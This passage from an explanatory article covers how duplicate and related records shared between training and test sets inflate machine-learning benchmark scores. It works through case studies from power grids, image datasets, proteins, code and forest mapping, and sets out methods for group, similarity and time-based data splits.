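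The results don't rule out an effect of a few points on Pearl when test samples share an image, but not a caption, with the training data. On these samples, the original training set gave an advantage of just 0.1 points, but 84% of them have the lowest possible rating, so changing the model hardly affects τ. Among samples with higher ratings, the advantage was 2.6 points, close to the 2.2 points for unseen images, but both figures are imprecise.

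### How far a leak reaches

In recordings, near-duplicates are usually close together in time, so researchers can measure how quickly the inflation fades as the time between training and test samples grows. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, did this with a public dataset from a laboratory power grid. The dataset has 78,368 rows of sensor readings and log data in 15 files, and the task is to tell attacks from natural events such as faults. Islam and Shihavuddin counted two rows as near-duplicates if the distance between them was below 0.1 after putting all 128 features on the same scale.

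The scores below are macro-F1 for LightGBM, with random guessing at about 0.50:

| Split | Test rows with a near-copy in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from all files | 45.8% | 0.905 |
| Random rows within each file | 46.0% | 0.906 |
| Whole files held out | 5.0% | 0.594 |
| Earlier rows of each scenario for training, later rows for testing | not reported | 0.601 |

The near-copy almost always came from the same file and lay within ten rows of the test row, and its label differed in only 0.4% of cases.

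Holding out whole files removes near-copies, but it also tests the model on unfamiliar recordings, which could be harder for other reasons. The split in the last row of the table helps to separate these effects, because every scenario in a file supplies both training and test rows, but the training rows are not next to the test rows. The score is almost as low as with whole files held out, so most of the fall comes from losing the neighbouring rows. Choosing new model settings for the whole-file split raised the score by only 0.009.

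The inflation shrank roughly exponentially with the distance d to the nearest training row, in proportion to e^(−d/2.5). By this formula, 14% of it remains at a distance of five rows and 2% at ten. The dataset contains about one in every 100 recorded measurements, so 2.5 rows correspond to about 250 original measurements. Islam and Shihavuddin used this curve to predict the scores of five other splits to within 0.02, which strongly suggests that neighbouring rows caused the inflation.

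The 45.8% probably understates the leak. If macro-F1 behaved like accuracy and the model got every near-copied row right, it would still need a score of about 0.83 on the other rows to reach 0.905 overall. It scores only 0.594 on unfamiliar files, so rows just outside the threshold must have raised the overall score too.

For comparison, Islam and Shihavuddin simulated two power grids. The simulated data contained no near-copies, and holding out whole days lowered the score by only 0.009 on one grid and 0.026 on the other. This suggests that a group split lowers scores only slightly when there are no near-copies. However, the best models had nearly solved both simulated tasks, so related rows may not have raised their scores. On data from a laboratory gas pipeline, the difference was 0.051.

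### CIFAR and Big Transfer

Two older studies found much smaller effects. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated CIFAR test images (3.3% in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100) with new ones from the same source and called the resulting test sets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The training sets stayed the same. They then compared the error rates of six neural networks:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
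|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

On average, error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100. The abstract gives relative increases in error of 9% to 14% but describes them as a drop in accuracy.

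The ranking did not change on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC swapped places. Their scores originally differed by one test image in 10,000 (0.01 percentage points) and now differed by five, so the swap means very little.

Even these small increases probably overstate the inflation, because the new images seem to be harder than the old ones. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 made 2,605 errors, about 26 of them on the 891 images with a duplicate in training. On ciFAIR-100, it made 2,924 errors, which means it got at least 35% of the roughly 995 new images wrong, compared with about 28% of the original images without a duplicate in training. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 16% for the new images and 5% for the originals. Barz and Denzler accepted a new image only if it did not duplicate any of its three closest neighbours in the existing data, which may have favoured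 unusual images.

Big Transfer, an image classifier from Google, is trained first on JFT-300M, a general collection of about 300 million images, and then on the task itself. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) looked for test images with near-duplicates in JFT-300M. They found 6,470 in ImageNet and between 412 and 600 in each of four smaller test sets. Removing these images from the test sets changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

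Kolesnikov and colleagues also removed the near-duplicates from JFT-300M and retrained the model. Accuracy on the five full test sets was at most 0.3 points lower than with the original collection. This comparison isolates the effect of the duplicates particularly well, because the test images stayed the same and fewer than 50,000 training images, or less than 0.02%, were removed.

These results are weak evidence about duplicates labelled for the same task. JFT-300M has its own categories, and about a fifth of its automatically assigned labels are wrong, so a copy does not necessarily reveal the test label. The model also scored between 87.8% and 99.7%, so copies could not have raised its scores much.

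Removing near-duplicates from the ImageNet test set even raised accuracy, from 80.3% to 81.3%, for a version trained only on ImageNet's training images. The near-duplicates made up 879 of the 50,000 test images, so the model must have classified only about a quarter of them correctly. This fits the finding by Ramos and colleagues that nearly all identical images shared by ImageNet's training and validation sets have conflicting labels.

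### When rankings change

Duplicates change scores without changing the ranking if all models benefit from them in the same way. Suppose that every model gets all the leaked records right. With leak rate L and accuracy a_clean on the clean records, the earlier formula for the total score becomes

S = L + (1 − L) × a_clean.

The model with the highest a_clean then also has the highest S, and the differences between models are multiplied by 1 − L. In CIFAR-100, 10% of the test images are duplicates, so the formula predicts that differences on the original test set will be 0.90 times those on ciFAIR-100. The best and worst networks differed by 10.8 points on the original test set and 12.0 points on ciFAIR-100, a ratio of 0.90.

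Larson and Leach also compared ResNet-50 with two other neural networks on the malware images. The three networks ranked the same before and after deduplication on each of the five affected benchmarks, although many of the differences between them were within the margin of error. LightGBM, a simpler method, was within 5.1 points of ResNet-50 on six of the seven benchmarks under a random split, but its score fell more than ResNet-50's after deduplication. Random splits alone therefore understate the neural network's advantage.

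Duplicates reverse the order of two models when the worse one gains more from them, by a margin larger than the better one's lead. This is most likely when the models' scores are close and they differ in how well they memorize. When trained on the original Spica data, Pearl would rank first on the Polaris test set among the 33 metrics that Zhang and colleagues compared. Without the copies, its score is 3.7 points lower and it ranks 12th. It falls eleven places because many of the scores are close together, which also makes its exact new rank uncertain, but three metrics are clearly ahead of all the others.

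Pearl's published results do not include the Polaris test set, so they are not affected. However, three later papers use Polos as a baseline on the Nebula test set, although its training set contains 24.4% of that test set. Zhang and colleagues report that training with the copies raises Polos's score there by 1.7 points. The leak therefore makes the newer methods' improvement over Polos look smaller than it is.

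The change is larger in the power-grid data. Islam and Shihavuddin measured how strongly the scores of five methods depended on having near-copies in the training set. The effect was 27 times as large for the method that benefited most as for the one that benefited least. Ranking the methods by this effect gave the same order as ranking them by their random-split scores, except that one neighbouring pair was reversed. The random-split scores therefore mostly reflected how well each method could use near-copies.

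Islam and Shihavuddin also tested three newer neural networks for tabular data: TabICLv2, FT-Transformer and TabM. Under the random split, these scored between 0.63 and 0.77, far below LightGBM's 0.905. With whole files held out, all four methods scored 0.59 to 0.60. When they restricted LightGBM so that it scored about as well as FT-Transformer under the random split, its score fell by only 0.029 on the held-out files. LightGBM's large lead therefore seems to have come from its greater capacity to memorize. The methods may still differ in quality. Random guessing would score 0.50, so there may be too little to learn from one file about another for any method to stand out.

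A leak can also make one method look clearly better when it isn't. When Islam and Shihavuddin gave a conventional decision-tree method and a simulated quantum method the same limited data, the conventional one scored about 0.03 higher under the random split. When they held out whole files instead, the order reversed in 7 of 20 choices of test files. The protein-binding models Pafnucy and GEMS also swapped ranks when researchers retrained them on filtered data, although the redesign of GEMS complicates that comparison.

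Barz and Denzler caution that their reassuring result is limited because all six networks they tested were large enough to memorize the entire training set. A smaller network that handled new images equally well but could not memorize the duplicates would have scored lower on the original CIFAR test sets. Researchers might never have published it, so it would not appear in any ranking.

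## How to split data so that related records stay together

Researchers can keep related records instead of deleting them if they choose a split that never separates them. Methods for choosing such a split differ in what researchers must know about the records and in how much data they use up.

### Splitting by patient, ship or recording

If the dataset names the source of every record, a group split takes three steps:

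1. Choose the unit that will be new when people use the model, such as the patient.
2. Assign each unit at random to the training, validation or test set.
3. Put every record in the same set as its unit, along with any altered copies.

Assigning each unit entirely to the training set or the test set keeps its records together, but records related in other ways can still end up in both sets. For example, a split by patient can put scans from one hospital in both. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for biomedical data, lists subjects, batches, studies and time periods as possible units.

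In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured how a group split affects the classification of tugs, tankers, cargo ships and passenger ships by their underwater sound. They used each ship's identification number to keep all its recordings together, and grouped recordings of background noise by day. The table gives accuracy and its standard deviation over five splits. Swin, ViT and MobileNet are image classifiers, applied here to images of the sound's frequencies over time.

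| Dataset and model | Random split | Split by ship |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, Swin | 71.0% ± 2.9 | 58.8% ± 7.7 |
| VTUAD, Swin | 88.8% ± 0.3 | 41.6% ± 6.9 |
| UniqueShip, MobileNet | 72.8% ± 0.3 | 61.7% ± 1.2 |
| UniqueShip, ViT | 83.7% ± 0.4 | 65.0% ± 2.7 |
| UniqueShip, Swin | 82.6% ± 0.4 | 66.5% ± 1.2 |

Swin scored 89.3% on VTUAD's official split, about the same as on a random split, so the official split seems to leak just as much.

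A split by ship also leaves fewer ships for training, which could lower accuracy by itself. On UniqueShip this effect is small. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships, with the amount of audio fixed, raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. A split by ship trains on 80% of the ships, and going from 80% to 100% is about a third of a doubling, so the missing ships should account for less than one of the 11 to 19 points that the models lost. VTUAD, however, has only 93 ships, five of them tankers. If the validation and test sets each include a tanker, at most three remain for training. Part of the 47-point fall probably comes from this shortage.

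Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, found a smaller effect in 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people. Albzour cross-validated two classifiers that recognise leukaemia cells, first assigning images to folds at random, then keeping all of each person's images in the same fold. The AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.880 for LightGBM and from 0.916 to 0.878 for a support vector machine. Both drops are 0.039 when calculated from the unrounded values.

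Both classifiers used features from a network that had not trained on these cells. Albzour expects a network trained on these cells would gain more when the training and test sets share patients, but did not test this. On a separate set of 28 new patients, the two classifiers scored only 0.744 and 0.781. This further drop is larger than the one from the group split, so shared patients were not the only reason cross-validation overstated performance on new patients.

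Group splits also make scores less precise, because the number of groups matters more than the number of records. If each group has m records whose errors have a correlation of ρ, then n test records carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 28 patients supplied 1,867 images, or about 67 each. With a correlation of 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 250 independent images.

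When Albzour resampled patients instead of images, the 95% interval for AUC was 0.767 to 0.934 for the best network and 0.468 to 0.797 for the weakest. The two networks may still differ even though these intervals overlap, because both were tested on the same patients and an interval for their difference could be narrower. A test that treated the images as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷¹ for that difference, which greatly overstates the evidence. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) warns of the same mistake with overlapping windows of sensor data. Windows that overlap by 75% produce about four times as many test records as windows that don't overlap, but not four times as much evidence, even if each person's data is on only one side of the split.

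### Splitting by duplicate group

If nobody recorded the sources, researchers can build duplicate groups from a similarity search and assign each whole group to the training or test set. Single-linkage clustering, which can be done with union-find, puts records in the same group if a chain of matches connects them, so no pair the search found crosses the split. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, recommends this method for cases like video frames.

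The drawback is that chains can swallow a dataset. Suppose that twelve recordings of machines have these main frequencies, and that two recordings count as near-duplicates if they differ by at most 5 hertz:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 114 | 118 | 122 | 127 | 131 | 135 | 139 | 143 | 147 | 180 | 210 |

Each recording from A to J is within 5 hertz of the next, so single linkage puts these ten in one group, although A and J are 37 hertz apart. If this group goes into training, the test set contains only K and L, the two most unusual recordings, and the model's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If the group goes into the test set, the model has only K and L to learn from.

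A threshold of 4 hertz would break the chain between D and E and give groups of four and six, but D and E could then end up on opposite sides of the split. A better solution is to keep the threshold at 5 hertz, put A to D in the test set and delete E. This leaves four test recordings and seven training recordings, with no near-duplicate pair between the two sets.

*GraphPart*, a method for biological sequences, works similarly. It does not merge two clusters if the result would exceed the intended size of one part of the split. It then moves or deletes sequences until no pair in different parts exceeds the similarity threshold.

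Deleting a test record instead of a training record also removes a leak, but it changes what the test measures. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, drops test pages that are too similar to any training page, because criminals build many sites from the same kit and the kit can rarely be identified from the data. The remaining test pages are less typical and may be harder to classify. Lobandi and colleagues kept their test images and withheld 10,955 near-duplicates of them from training, only 1.4% of the collection. Accuracy fell by another 0.7 points when they also removed training images from the same web pages as test images, a relation their groups did not capture.

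### Clusters that don't respect their threshold

For proteins and peptides (short chains of amino acids), researchers often build the groups with MMseqs2, a fast program for clustering sequences. *Refnd*, a July 2026 paper that introduces a splitting tool of the same name, tested MMseqs2 on 11,059 peptides that kill microbes. MMseqs2 was supposed to put peptides that were at least 50% identical in the same cluster. When the data were split by cluster, a substantial fraction of the test peptides still had a training peptide above that threshold. MMseqs2 does not compare every pair, so it can place similar sequences in different clusters.

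The Refnd tool links similar peptides and divides large groups into densely connected communities. It then deletes any training peptide still linked to a test peptide. A few pairs above 50% remained because Refnd also uses an approximate search. The table gives correlations between predicted and measured potency. The two rows by similarity come from one random split, and the others are averages over ten splits.

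| Test peptides | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Random split, closest training peptide at least 80% identical (1,494 peptides) | 0.631 | 0.729 |
| Random split, closest training peptide at most 50% identical (231 peptides) | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| Split by MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Split by Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's lead over the linear model shrank from 0.065 under the random split to 0.022 with MMseqs2, and disappeared with Refnd. Much of that lead therefore seems to have depended on training peptides that were similar to test peptides.

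*Refnd* attributes the lower correlations to reduced leakage. It kept the training sets the same size, so training set size doesn't explain the drop, but the test peptides also changed and may have been harder. The paper describes the number of deleted peptides as small, but the average training, validation and test sets add up to about 8,870 peptides, so the procedure removed about a fifth of the data.

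### The highest similarity or the total

A similarity split aims either to cap the similarity between any training record and any test record, as GraphPart does, or to minimise the total similarity between the two sets.

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, chose the second aim for their splitting tool, DataSAIL. For a split π that assigns each item x to a set π(x), DataSAIL minimises

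L(π) = Σ [π(x) ≠ π(x′)] × sim(x, x′) × κ(x) × κ(x′), summed over all pairs of items.

- The bracket is 1 if the two items are in different sets and 0 if they are in the same set.
- sim(x, x′) is their similarity.
- κ(x) is the number of records in x, because an item can be a single record or a whole cluster.

The user sets what share of the data each set should receive, because otherwise the best solution would be to put everything in one set. DataSAIL has to come close to these shares. It can also keep the mix of classes the same in every set. This matters if similar records tend to share a label, because a similarity split could otherwise put nearly all of one class in one set.

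Joeres and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. DataSAIL groups the records into clusters, usually 50, then uses a standard optimisation program to assign the clusters to sets. In their test, using more than 150 clusters did not improve the results further.

To compare splits, they divide L by the total similarity of all pairs. This scaled score depends heavily on the sizes of the sets. If a random split gives the sets shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ of the records, a pair falls into different sets with probability 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²). That is 0.34 for shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, but only 0.04 for shares of 98%, 1% and 1%. Scores are therefore comparable only between splits with the same proportions.

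A low total similarity between the training and test sets doesn't rule out copies. Suppose 1,000 training records and 100 test records have an average similarity of 0.2. The 100,000 pairs between the sets have a total similarity of 20,000. If every test record has one exact copy among the training records, 100 of these similarities rise from 0.2 to 1, which adds only 80 to the total, or 0.4%. But the leak rate rises from zero to 100%, and 1-NN can answer every test question by copying the label of the matching training record.

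In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) report scaled scores of 0.31 to 0.35 for random splits of MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry datasets. Scaffold splits, which keep molecules with the same core structure together, scored 0.33 to 0.34, no better than random, because closely related molecules form only a small share of all pairs. DataSAIL's splits scored lower on all 14 datasets, between 0.14 and 0.31.

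A cap has the opposite weakness, since a cap of 0.5 would allow every training record to have a similarity of 0.49 to every test record. An older measure takes each test record's similarity to its closest training record and averages these values. Joeres and colleagues consider it incomplete because it counts only the largest leak for each test record. That is an advantage for detecting copies, because 1-NN uses only the closest training record. It makes sense to combine the two aims by first keeping near-duplicates together and then minimising the total similarity between the resulting groups.

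### Records with two parts

Some records describe a pair, such as a protein and a ligand, or a user and a film. If only the users are new in the test set, a model can predict a rating from what other people thought of the film. If only the films are new, it can rely on how generously the user usually rates films. Neither test measures how well the model would do when both are new.

The same shortcut exists in genetics, where models predict whether a change to a protein is harmful. Joeres and colleagues cite evidence that a model can do extremely well by giving each change the most common label for its protein, if the training set includes other changes to that protein. They also cite a study in which many models that predict which proteins interact did very well under random splits but hardly better than chance on pairs unlike the training data.

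To keep the training and test sets from sharing any users or films, a researcher splits the users and the films independently, then keeps a rating only if its user and film belong to the same set. With 80% of users and 80% of films in training, a random assignment puts 64% of ratings in the training set and 4% in the test set, and discards the remaining 32%. If the model will only recommend new films to existing users, separating the films is enough.

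Li, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Leak Proof PDBBind*, applied caps to both parts of the protein–ligand complexes in PDBbind. No training protein may have a sequence similarity above 0.5 to a protein in the validation or test set, and no training ligand a similarity above 0.99 to a ligand there. Between the validation and test sets, the limits are 0.9 and 0.99. They built the split within each category of protein:

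1. Choose five complexes at random to start the test set.
2. Add every complex with a protein similarity above 0.9 or a ligand similarity above 0.99 to one in the test set. Repeat with the new members until no more qualify.
3. During this process, move complexes with a protein similarity between 0.5 and 0.9 to the validation set.
4. Extend the validation set in the same way, with limits of 0.5 and 0.99, and use the rest for training.
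5. Combine the categories and delete training complexes whose ligands are still too similar to those in the other sets.

This produced 11,513 training, 2,422 validation and 4,860 test complexes. The ligand cap excludes little more than identical molecules, and is looser than the 0.9 cap that PDBbind CleanSplit uses. Li and colleagues chose it because a model should learn that similar ligands can bind differently to different proteins.

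The protein cap can also miss near-duplicates, because proteins in different categories were assigned a similarity of zero without being compared. The categories came from keywords in the data files, so two nearly identical proteins with different keywords could end up on opposite sides of the split.

Even so, the leak-proof split seems to rank methods more realistically. After training on the original PDBbind data, which shared complexes with the leak-proof test set, the neural network DeepDTA had the lowest error of four methods on that test set (1.34 kcal/mol). On 115 newer complexes chosen to be unlike PDBbind, it came third with an error of 1.98, behind two methods with errors of 1.62 and 1.80. After retraining on the leak-proof training set, it also came third on the leak-proof test set, with an error of 2.29.

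In their 2026 comparison, Joeres and colleagues computed the scaled total similarity for this split and for three DataSAIL splits with the same proportions:

| Split | Scaled total similarity |
|---|---|
| Leak Proof PDBBind | 0.448 |
| DataSAIL, separating ligands only | 0.633 |
| DataSAIL, separating proteins only | 0.545 |
| DataSAIL, separating both | 0.428 |

With these proportions, a random split would score about 0.54, so separating only one side was no better than random by this measure. DataSAIL's two-sided split scored lowest, but only by 0.02, and the score is the quantity that DataSAIL minimises. The comparison doesn't show which split has fewer close matches, which Leak Proof PDBBind caps directly and DataSAIL does not.

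DataSAIL doesn't always produce the best split by its own measure. On PINDER, a dataset of interacting proteins, the original split scored 0.007 and DataSAIL's scored 0.014, where lower is better. The original split was made by comparing protein structures as well as sequences. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* argues that splits by sequence alone still leak heavily, and recommends comparing the three-dimensional surfaces where two proteins meet.

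### Splits by time and blocks with a gap

A split by time trains on records before a certain date and tests on later ones. This suits forecasting because the model never trains on later records, but old records can reappear in the test set. Li and colleagues point out that chemists keep testing new drugs on familiar proteins and known drugs on new proteins, so a split of PDBbind by year still has near-identical proteins and ligands on both sides. For PLINDER, another protein–ligand dataset, Joeres and colleagues report a scaled total similarity of 0.368 for a split by time and 0.068 for one of the dataset creators' splits by similarity. Different set sizes may explain part of the difference.

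A single cut-off date also tests only one period. Walk-forward validation tests several by moving the cut-off forward in steps. If the second half of a recording is divided into five equal test blocks, for example, the model trains on 50% of the recording before the first block and 90% before the last, or 70% on average, and the first half is never tested. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% each time and tests every record, but it lets the model learn from records later than the test data.

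If forecasting isn't the aim, folds can be continuous stretches of the recording. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) notes that these use as much training and test data as shuffled folds, but only the test rows near the edge of a stretch have close neighbours in training. Leaving a gap between the training and test rows removes those neighbours too.

If a one-hour recording is cut into ten-second windows that start one second apart, each window overlaps the nine before it and the nine after it. When a random fifth of the windows go to the test set, a training window avoids overlapping any test window only if all 18 of its neighbours are also in training, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%. Deleting the training windows that overlap test windows would therefore leave almost no training data. If the test set is instead one continuous fifth of the recording,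 the researcher has to delete only nine training windows on each side of it, or 18 of about 2,870.

Splitting a time series after cutting it into windows can make a model's error look much lower than it is. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports that doing so lowered a neural network's measured error in ten-fold cross-validation from 2.09 to 1.68.

The gap between training and test rows should also cover the time over which neighbouring rows remain informative. On the power-grid data, most of the inflation was gone at a distance of ten rows. In finance, where a label such as next week's return depends on later rows, the gap has to cover that week as well. If a signature such as a microphone's hum lasts for the whole recording, no gap helps, and the researcher has to hold out whole recordings.

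*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes another blocked split for data from a ship. It divides the record into three blocks, trains a separate model on the first 90% of each block and tests it on the last 10%. The models share no data, so comparing their scores shows how consistent the results are between voyages or seasons. But each model is trained on only 30% of the record, and overlapping windows would still need a gap before each test part.

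### Choosing and reporting a split

The following procedure combines these methods:

1. **State what will be new.** Write down whether the model will face new patients, new machines, later dates or new pairs, and choose the unit accordingly.
2. **Build the groups before anything else.** Link records that share a unit, then add the pairs from a duplicate search. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, advises grouping each source record with everything derived from it before splitting.
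3. **Check the groups.** Count them for each class and inspect the largest. If one group is too big for any set, look for false matches first, then cut it and delete the training records that still match a test record.
4. **Assign whole groups to training, validation and test sets.** Augment or oversample only afterwards, and only in the training set. For time series, leave gaps between the sets.
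5. **Measure the leak rate again.** Compare every test record with every training record, whatever their groups, and preferably with a second similarity measure.
6. **Run 1-NN and the trained models on a random split and on the chosen split.** Use the same representation and similarity measure for 1-NN both times.
7. **Publish the result with the split itself.** Give the unit, the similarity measure and threshold, the number of groups in each set, the number of deleted records and the leak rate. Report the 1-NN score next to the model's, with error bars from resampling groups.

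If 1-NN's score drops sharply from the random split to the grouped split while the trained model's drops only a little, the model relied less on related records than its random-split score might suggest. If both drop to about the same low level, the model's lead over 1-NN on the random split is poor evidence that it learned anything that carries over to new groups.

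## Whether repeats that occur in the world count as leakage

A split that keeps related records together can also make a test too hard. Search users repeat one another's questions, programmers copy code, and a smartwatch usually stays with one owner. If a model will receive repeats of its training records once deployed, a test that excludes them may understate how well it will perform.

### The argument for keeping repeats

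Set out in steps, the defence of a random split is this:

1. A test score should estimate how often the model will be right on the records that users send.
2. Users will send near-copies of training records about as often as such copies occur within the dataset.
3. A random split preserves that rate, so the leak rate L equals the share of users' records with a near-duplicate in the training set.
4. The random-split score is therefore correct, and a score without the repeats is too low.

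Let q be the share of users' records that have a near-duplicate in training. If the model does as well on users' repeats and new records as on leaked and clean test records, its accuracy in use is

U = q × a_leaked + (1 − q) × a_clean,

and the random-split score S misses it by

S − U = (L − q) × (a_leaked − a_clean).

So the random-split score is correct if q equals L, and the clean score is correct if q is zero. It doesn't matter here whether the leaked records are easier for other reasons, because users benefit from easy repeats too.

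In the earlier example with a leak rate of 0.32, 1-NN got 98% of leaked and 60% of clean records right, and the trained model 80% and 68%. Their accuracy in use would be:

| Users' records with a near-duplicate in training | 1-NN | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| 5% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| 32% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 82.8% | 75.2% |

With enough repeats, copying the closest label really is the better product.

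Natural Questions supports the view that repeats that occur in the world aren't leakage, because it consists of real search queries and people search for the same things. If about a third of future queries repeat a training question, as in the test set, BART's 26.5% is a fair estimate of its accuracy in use, even though nearly all its correct answers occur in the training set.

### Repeats that come from the collection

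The weak step is the claim that users repeat records as often as the dataset does, because the number of repeats in a dataset often depends on how someone gathered it. Chopra (2026) measured this for source code in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, using a random sample of 306 public repositories. A snapshot of a repository holds one version of each file, while its full history holds every version, which amounts to 19 times the current code in a typical repository and 89 times in 25 mature projects. About nine tenths of a changed file already existed before the change. If a researcher splits such a history at random and a file has 30 versions, any version in the test set will almost certainly have others in the training set. The programmers who will use the model are the same whether the researcher collected snapshots or histories, so the two leak rates can't both match their behaviour.

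Some repeats are plain errors. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) examined seven public datasets that pair vulnerable code with its repaired version, and found that removing duplicates cut the total from 304,726 pairs to 100,745. The duplicates included pairs whose "vulnerable" and "repaired" code differed only in spacing, which programmers' copying habits don't explain.

Time is another problem, because a copy within a dataset may match a record collected later, whereas a new record can match only those already collected. Allamanis points out that developers often train a tool on the codebase in which it will work, but the tool still meets only code written after training. A random split of file versions would let the tool learn from a later version and be tested on an earlier one. Training on older code and testing on newer code avoids this and keeps the repetition the tool would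 meet in use.

The defence also covers only claims about how well a system serves its users. A search company can fairly count BART's correct answers to repeated questions, but a researcher who says that BART can answer questions it has never seen needs the score on new questions, even if users rarely ask any.

### Code that programmers copy

Programmers copy code on a large scale. Chopra cites a study by Lopes and colleagues that found that 70% of files on GitHub were clones. Whether a tool's users will run it on copied code depends on what the tool does.

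Allamanis argues that code completion tools mostly won't encounter duplicates in use, because a programmer who reuses a function pastes it whole instead of typing it, which leaves the tool nothing to complete. Duplicates are common in the input to JsNice, a service that suggests readable variable names for JavaScript code whose names have been shortened or scrambled. Its developers told Allamanis that people often submit bundles containing various versions of common libraries. Allamanis agrees that duplicates belong in both the training and the test data for that use.

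The choice makes a large difference to the scores. All the models below trained on data with duplicates:

| Model and task | Score with copies of training files in the test set | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| JsNice, variable names (accuracy) | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| PHOG, completing identifiers (accuracy) | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| PHOG, completing text strings (accuracy) | 43.9% | 25.6% |
| code2vec, naming functions (F1) | 51.0 | 44.7 |

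For PHOG, the lower figures reflect what a programmer would notice. Both JsNice scores are valid, but for different users. Someone who submits only original code should expect about 34%, while someone who submits mostly well-known libraries could see more than 55%.

Whether to keep duplicates for training is a separate decision. On test files without copies, JsNice scored 34.4% after training with duplicates and 29.4% after training without them, while code2vec did slightly better without them. Chopra similarly distinguishes between models that learn to write whole files, for which 30 versions of one file are mostly repetition, and models that learn to edit code, which need the successive versions.

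Newer work on clone detectors, which find pieces of code that do the same job, reaches a stricter conclusion. The detectors' training sets cover between 10 and 104 functions, such as sorting a list. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025) argues that real projects contain clones of far more functions, so a detector will mostly encounter functions missing from its training data. This depends on the clones being spread over many functions instead of concentrated in a few common ones, but the paper's example from practice supports it. When developers discover a vulnerability, they search for copies of the faulty code, and nobody could have put that fault in the training set beforehand. So even though the task is to find repeats, the test still needs functions that are not in the training data.

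### Forest and soil maps

Places close together on a map are like near-duplicates, since they tend to share climate, soil and vegetation. Ecologists measure a variable at some places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to map it everywhere else. Some of them evaluate the map with spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole regions or removes training points near each test point. Critics argue that this makes the test unrealistic, because many places on the finished map also lie near a measured one.

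Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, mapped the weight of living trees per hectare in central Africa. They averaged data from forest inventories of 11.8 million trees over one-kilometre squares. In random ten-fold cross-validation, their model explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.53). When they held out clusters of squares up to 150 km across, R² fell to 0.14. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, close to the 82 they got by always predicting the average.

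They also removed all training squares within a given distance of each test square. R² was 0.50 without this buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km. A second model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. The satellite and climate data could predict a square's location to within about 25 km, so the full model could have used them as a substitute for coordinates.

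The reply came from Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They took an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so that they could calculate the real error of any model. They drew samples of 500 squares in three ways, 500 times each, trained a model on each sample and compared several estimates of its error with the real one:

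- A separate random sample of the whole map gave an unbiased estimate, even though some of its points lay close to training points.
- Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training points were spread over the map, but too optimistic when they were clustered.
- Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overstated the error in all three cases.

The second finding supports part of Ploton's criticism, because Ploton's inventories were clustered in logging areas with large gaps between them. The third may be partly due to the settings, since Wadoux and colleagues removed training points within 350 km of a test point, and a circle of that radius covers a quarter of their study area. They object that removing nearby points forces the model to extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions. Ploton and colleagues had tried to prevent that by discarding test squares whose conditions fell outside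 the range of the remaining training data.

The two teams were also partly answering different questions. Wadoux and colleagues wanted to measure a map's accuracy, and they complain that nobody has explained how validating a model differs from validating its map. The comparison with coordinates suggests one difference. It shows that Ploton's satellite and climate data added little beyond proximity, whichever cross-validation better estimates the map's error. A map can be fairly accurate near its measured points even when the model has learned almost nothing about what makes forests heavy.

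All four researchers who wrote the critique then helped to test a compromise. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, kept the random folds but gave more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas. Suppose that 80% of the test points lie in a well-sampled region with an average error of 10 tonnes, and 20% in a thinly sampled one with an average error of 30 tonnes. The plain average is 14 tonnes, but if the thinly sampled region makes up 70% of the map, the map's average error is 24 tonnes.

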